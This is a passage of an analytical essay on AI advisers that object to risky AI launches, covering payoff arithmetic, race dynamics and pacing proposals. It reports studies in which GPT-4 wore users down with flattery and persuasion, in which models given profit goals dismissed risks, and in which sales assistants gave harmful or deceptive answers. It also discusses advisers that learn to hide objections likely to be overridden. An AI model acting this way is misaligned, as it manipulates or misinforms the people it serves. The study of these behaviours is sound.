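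The rules are more about how the principal decides than about what she would lose by heeding the advice. The suggested answer includes no estimate of how likely the model is to be deceptive, or of what she would lose in a 90-day pause. Involving the board and auditors could also extend the consultation from minutes to days or weeks. That may be reasonable before a 90-day pause, but the adviser should estimate how long each step will take.

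### When the adviser argues back

An adviser can waste a principal's time by refusing to drop a point. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person. In many of them, the consultants questioned the model's answers or asked it to justify them.

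GPT-4 answered such questions by defending its recommendation more forcefully. At first it added more supporting statistics. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider range of arguments and appeals. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, said a person might accept the answer because they had been persuaded or because they were worn down.

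Walsh gives no figures for the time this took, but a 500-word defence takes about two minutes to read, so ten rounds would add roughly 20 minutes to a consultation. The principal loses that time whether or not she gives in. If she gives in to a false alarm, she also loses the 30 days.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, criticises the study for using a 2023 version of GPT-4 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model may have been entitled to defend its choice. An adviser that has found a real flaw also shouldn't drop its objection just because the chief executive is annoyed, but it can keep its conclusion without repeating the case for it. If she offers new evidence, it should revise its estimate. Otherwise, it should say that the estimate stands and stop.

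The researchers recommend checking an AI's claims outside the conversation and using separate "judge agents" to criticise its output. A judge agent could examine the objection while the chief executive reads it, so this check need not add to the delay.

An AI can disagree without prolonging the discussion. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes earlier research in which an AI played devil's advocate to teams predicting risks. The teams examined the information more carefully and still reached their decisions. People often play devil's advocate badly because they struggle to argue for things they don't believe.

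### Can developers afford to sell such advisers?

A developer whose adviser objects may lose customers to one whose adviser doesn't. MacAskill and Davidson consider a broader version of this problem. They argue that the character of AI systems, such as how honest or obedient they are, will greatly affect society. The main counterargument is that a developer's choices about character will make little difference, because competition will force developers to sell whatever character customers and governments want, and users will ignore or reprogram an AI that resists them.

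They accept that this narrows the choice but give several reasons why some choice remains. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok already behave differently, and all have found users. Customers' expectations can also change, so early products could influence what later customers demand. People used to advisers that raise ethical concerns may be shocked by one that doesn't, and people used to pure obedience may resent any challenge.

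Their most relevant reply is that there may be "minor design changes that yield large social benefits at negligible cost". This applies especially to rare situations. Constitutional crises are so uncommon that hardly anyone chooses an AI for how it would behave in one. A developer can therefore prepare its AI to behave well in them without losing sales.

Objections to major launches are similarly rare. A company that hears two objections in three years will probably choose its AI by how well it does the thousands of ordinary tasks in between. An adviser that raised minor objections to those tasks would be much harder to sell, which is another reason to set the threshold for objecting carefully.

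The argument is weaker for a product sold specifically to advise on major decisions, because customers would then judge it by its objections. It also considers only the developer's costs. An objection that costs the developer almost no sales may still cost the chief executive a month of sales, and she may remember that when the contract comes up for renewal. A developer can reduce this risk by improving the fallback and the test that would lift the objection, since both reduce what the customer loses by following the advice.

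### Will the adviser fall silent when its warning is expensive?

The main danger is that developers will train advisers to get their objections heeded. An adviser can do this most easily by raising only objections the principal will accept, and she is least likely to accept the ones that would set her back the most.

The share of objections heeded is therefore a bad measure of success. If the chief executive heeds half of the adviser's objections at random, consulting it is worth about $7.3 million per launch. If the adviser then learns to predict which half she will override and stops raising those, she heeds 100 per cent of its objections, but consulting it is still worth about $7.3 million. She also no longer hears about the risks she is running, so she can't change her mind.

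Some research on advice, if applied carelessly, could encourage designers to make an adviser wrongly withhold objections that will probably be rejected. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) points out that people spend effort on advice that contradicts them, so advice they will probably reject is less worth giving. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that considers how likely people are to follow its advice and speaks only at critical moments. That makes sense for frequent small decisions. But for a major launch, heeding one of the adviser's objections gains the chief executive an average of $88 million, while spending ten minutes reading it costs her about $7,000, so the objection is worth raising even if the chance that she will heed it is only one in 10,000.

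Forethought's rules leave a similar gap. Under them, the adviser should not question how a user has framed a decision if it expects the user to find this frustrating. An executive who has already announced a launch date may find any challenge frustrating. The rules also call for more willingness to disagree when the stakes are high, so a developer would need to make clear which instruction takes priority.

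Current models show some of this behaviour. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight models reports with ambiguous signs of danger at a fictitious manufacturer. In one report, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator offered a reassuring explanation. The models recommended telling the board in 74.4 per cent of trials when given no business goal, and in 60.5 per cent when their instructions made profit the primary objective. The profit instructions also included a warning not to miss serious risks.

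If the launch adviser's correct and false objections both fell in that proportion, consulting it would be worth about $12.0 million instead of $14.8 million. The chief executive could not easily notice the loss, because she would see only that the adviser objected less often.

The more a company would lose by waiting, the more dangerous a product must be before an adviser should recommend waiting. But that loss doesn't change how dangerous the product is. In Eric So's experiment, models given a profit goal also rated the problem as less severe, even though they had read the same report. The models acknowledged the risk in over 99 per cent of their reasoning traces, but those with the profit goal more often used financial arguments to dismiss it.

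The effect has limits. Every model raised the alarm over unambiguous dangers, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, whatever its instructions. Three of the eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly changed their judgments of the ambiguous cases either. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, found similar differences between models under harsher conditions. They told AI sales assistants that revenue was all that mattered, then had simulated customers ask about products that might hurt them. Six of eight models gave seriously harmful or deceptive answers in 17 to 41 per cent of cases, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Unlike an adviser to a chief executive, those assistants were working against the people they talked to, but the results still show that a developer can build a model that resists commercial pressure.

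A company can protect its adviser's judgment by splitting the task between two models. One reads the test results and estimates the chance of harm without being told what the launch is worth or when it is due. The other applies the threshold, using the company's figures for G, L and b. The chief executive sees both results, so she learns how large the risk is even if the adviser recommends launching because waiting is too expensive.

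She can also test for the problem by having her staff give the adviser the same evidence twice, once for a launch worth $5 million and once for a launch worth $500 million. The estimated chance of harm should be the same both times, even if the recommendation differs.

Letting the model reason for longer may help too. In a small follow-up experiment by Eric So, the profit goal made OpenAI's o4-mini about 20 points more likely to dismiss a risk at low and default reasoning effort, but only 3 points more likely at high effort. If larger tests confirm this, a company that sets its adviser to low effort to save a few minutes could miss some of its most valuable warnings.

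## What can an adviser do when rivals will not hold back?

Suppose that the adviser is right about the flaw, that even a limited release would be dangerous, and that a rival will take the chief executive's customers while she waits. Explaining the objection better won't help, because she already believes it. She needs a way to wait without falling behind, so the adviser has to examine her rival as well as her launch.

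### Is the rival as close as she thinks?

In Forethought's scenario about a possibly deceptive model, the chief executive has heard only rumours that two competitors are close behind. An adviser can check these rumours against evidence such as a rival's test scores, its chip orders and how long it usually takes to release a model after announcing one.

Whether she should wait may depend on how close the rival is to launching. Suppose a rival that is ready to launch would take her customers and have an even chance of causing the same disaster, while a rival that is months away could do neither within 30 days. With the payoffs used earlier, heeding an objection gains her $88 million on average if the rival is months away and costs her $18 million on average if it is ready. She should wait unless she is more than 83 per cent sure that the rival is ready, and rumours alone rarely justify that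 much confidence.

Public evidence can mislead too, because AI companies don't release everything they build. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. A rival whose products look weak may therefore have a better model it hasn't released. And if the adviser finds that the rival really is close, the chief executive may be tempted to cut safety, as some of the race models predict.

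The rival that American companies as a group fear is usually China. According to Parekh (2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*), Amodei says these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 30-day delay would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of a lead that size, and ten such delays could use up all of it.

### "We wait if they wait"

If the rival is close, the adviser can look for a deal. Suppose two companies are about to launch similar models. The table shows the result each can expect in millions of dollars, with the chief executive's first and the rival's second. The figures are invented.

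| | The rival waits | The rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 20, 20 | −50, 30 |
| She launches | 30, −50 | −30, −30 |

If the rival waits, she earns 30 by launching and 20 by waiting. If the rival launches, she loses 30 by launching and 50 by waiting. Launching is better for her either way, and the same is true for the rival, so both launch and lose 30 when both could have earned 20 by waiting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the real race between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind.

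Now suppose she promises to wait as long as the rival waits, and to launch as soon as it launches. If the rival believes her, it can no longer get ahead by launching. It can choose only between 20 if both wait and −30 if both launch, so it waits.

An unconditional promise to wait would fail here, because the rival would launch and earn 30. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down as well, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A rival in that model can respond by moving resources from speed to safety, whereas in the table it can only launch or wait.

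The conditional promise includes a threat to release a model she knows is flawed. The rival may doubt that she would carry out the threat, and an adviser should be reluctant to help her make it. The adviser could instead propose that each company put down a deposit, which it forfeits if it launches early. If the deposit is more than $20 million, each company does better to wait whatever the other does, so neither has to threaten a dangerous launch.

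### How would each side check?

A public launch is visible to everyone, but a company could also sell the model quietly to a few large customers. If the rival tries this under the conditional promise, it earns 30 if she doesn't notice and loses 30 if she finds out in time to launch too. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection is above one in six. Checks must be stricter when launching alone is worth more. If it were worth 100 instead of 30, the chance of detection would have to be above 62 per cent.

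If the alternative is a race in which both lose 30, even a deal she cannot check is worth accepting when the rival is more than 29 per cent likely to keep it.

Training and internal use are harder to observe than sales. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside each leading AI company, with access like an employee's, and called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Banks already have a similar arrangement with resident supervisors. Anthropic committed to the step without waiting for others, and in October it agreed to assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

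An adviser could draft the chief executive's commitment in minutes. The draft should define "launch" to include quiet sales, give the date the wait ends, name the people who will check both companies, and state what happens if either company breaks the deal. Negotiating the deal could take weeks. If the launch has to wait for those talks, the delay is part of the cost of heeding the adviser's objection.

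She should show the draft to her lawyers before her rival sees it, because competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

### Can shared advice make rivals cooperate?

Ben Goldhaber, who has written several essays on AI advisers, thinks that they could make such deals easier. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, is concerned with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever more capable successors at an accelerating rate. The argument has three conditions:

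- people trust their AI advisers;
- the advisers deserve it, because they use reliable methods to find out what is true;
- the advisers share enough of those methods for people to trust the reasoning of each other's.

If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is dangerous, such advisers would all warn against it. Each government would hear the warning, know that the others had heard it, know that the others knew this too, and so on, which game theorists call *common knowledge*. Goldhaber argues that this shared knowledge would turn an adversarial game into a cooperative one. Rivals would understand the game they were in, make fewer moves out of fear or confusion, and get advice on how to verify an agreement. He adds that nobody should build the advisers to favour a particular policy, because that would destroy the trust the plan depends on.

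We can test this with the payoff table. Suppose a shared assessment reveals a danger that neither company had counted, and every launch costs each company an expected X million dollars. A company that launches alone now gets 30 − X and its rival gets −50 − X. If both launch, each gets −30 − 2X.

| Size of X | What each company does |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | Launches whatever the other does |
| 10 to 20 | Waits if it is confident enough that the other will |
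| Above 20 | Waits whatever the other does |

If both companies had assumed that X was zero and the assessment shows that it is 25, the news alone is enough to stop them. Common knowledge matters when X is between 10 and 20. At 15, for example, the chief executive does better to wait if the rival is more than 50% likely to wait too. Knowing that the rival has read the same assessment could raise her estimate above 50%. But if X is 5, the companies can still race even if they agree completely about the danger.

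The calculation assumes that a second launch adds as much danger as the first. If one launch made the disaster certain, a company would have less reason to hold back once its rival had launched.

It also assumes that both companies believe the assessment. If the chief executive sends her rival a report from her own adviser, the rival has reason to doubt it, because she gains customers if the rival waits and she doesn't. She would do better to send the test results and let the rival's adviser reach its own conclusion. Even if the two advisers agree, they may be making the same mistake, especially if their developers trained them on similar data.

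Goldhaber's follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, considers what happens if some groups listen to cautious models while others race ahead. He writes that this would turn a stag hunt, a game in which each player cooperates if the others do, into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one company puts the table's X at 15 and another puts it at 5. The second company launches, so the first launches too, even though it took the warning seriously.

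Goldhaber also warns that AI developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their models have about AI development. The problem is acute for the chief executive of an AI company, whose adviser may well be her own company's product. Goldhaber also worries that advisers may flatter, that it is hard to check whether advice is wise, and that trustworthy advisers may take longer to build than merely clever ones.

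Sharing a warning with a rival can be worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival's model has the same flaw and would cause the same disaster. If the rival reads her test results and fixes the flaw, that chance falls to zero. In the example where she also loses customers by waiting, she then gains $18 million on average by heeding the objection, instead of losing $18 million. She has to choose what to send, because a detailed account of a misuse flaw could help attackers if it leaked.

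### The employees' letter

AI developers have already tried something close to common knowledge, though the warnings came from people, not AI advisers. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of rival AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might move faster than people can understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

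According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By one count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz considers this its great merit, because people who disagree about whether a slowdown is needed now can still agree to prepare for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter played down the danger of human extinction.

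The government could already delay individual companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that is delayed alone can lose customers to the others, which is the problem the letter was meant to avoid.

By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly supported some form of limit. VandeHei and Allen point out that the companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but no new laws had been passed and the models were growing more powerful by the day. Anthropic had slowed some of its own work, but otherwise the companies were still racing despite agreeing about the danger.

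### The same delay for everyone

In November, Amodei set out five principles for a law. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. Regulators could block the training or release of a model whose safety had not kept up with its abilities. The law would also set a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI.

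*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen this initial wait. The wait itself would not stop the company from selling the model. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

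A law like this changes the payoffs in the same way the forfeited deposit does, if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. The companies still give up 60 to 90 days of faster research, but they all do so together.

The proposals spread among companies what they lose by heeding a warning, but don't shorten the time it takes to consult an AI adviser. Shortening it would help little, since even a 60-day wait is more than 500 times as long as a thorough review. The required tests and audits would add some time waiting for a verdict, but they would do so for every frontier company.

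Anthropic's conduct gives a rough idea of how much difference a common rule makes. The company has adopted a 14-day version of the wait on its own, as an experiment, but recommends that everybody wait four to six times as long. The Straits Times sees the gap as a sign of the competitive pressure on the company. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. If a system that nobody can stop is six model generations away, and no progress happens during the waits, one wait per generation would delay it by 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Both estimates are probably too high, because a company can use older models to keep improving its next one while it waits.

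### Would the rules protect the leaders?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that compliance is a fixed cost that a large company with one family of models can absorb, but a business that builds many small custom models can't.

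Sacks's objection depends on which companies the law covers. Amodei's rules would cover only those at or near the frontier, which would spare most small firms. But safety advocates warn that small models can also be dangerous, particularly those that users can download and modify. If lawmakers extended the rules to small models, the objection would become much stronger.

A leading company might also like a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. But the wait might not protect Anthropic's lead. It applies to a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it might bind the leader first while companies behind it caught up.

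In September, Sacks told the labs to slow down on their own if they were worried, and said that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In the payoff table, a company loses 50 if it is the only one to follow this advice.

Liability could change that without requiring regulators to approve anything, if a company expected to pay enough for a harmful launch. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

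### Developers in other countries

An American law can't make a Chinese company wait. Amodei proposes seeking safety agreements with China while tightening controls on exports to it, so that the United States is far enough ahead to take time for caution. The two aims may conflict, because China has less reason to accept limits from a country that is restricting its supply of chips. There has been some cooperation, though, such as a hotline Amodei mentions on which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other.

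Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model or build on it. A government could forbid a company to publish its weights, but once they are public, it can't make every user wait 90 days.

China may accept some limits. In a speech in July, its leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged open-source AI but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. An adviser should therefore treat China's response as uncertain and update its estimate as the policy develops.

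### Waiting alone

If the rival is close, refuses a deal and is not restrained by law, the chief executive has to choose between losing ground and launching a model she believes is dangerous. Häggström thinks the choice is easy when the danger is the end of the world, because a company on course to cause that should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. He agrees with those who want AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger, but other writers on AI risk dispute this proposal.

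For smaller dangers, whether she should wait depends on how much harm waiting would prevent. The adviser should give her an estimate of that, along with an estimate of what she would lose. If waiting would lose her $70 million and cut the chance of a disaster only from 50 to 49 per cent, she may reasonably launch. If it would cut the chance from 50 to 10 per cent, she has a strong reason to wait even though her rival won't.
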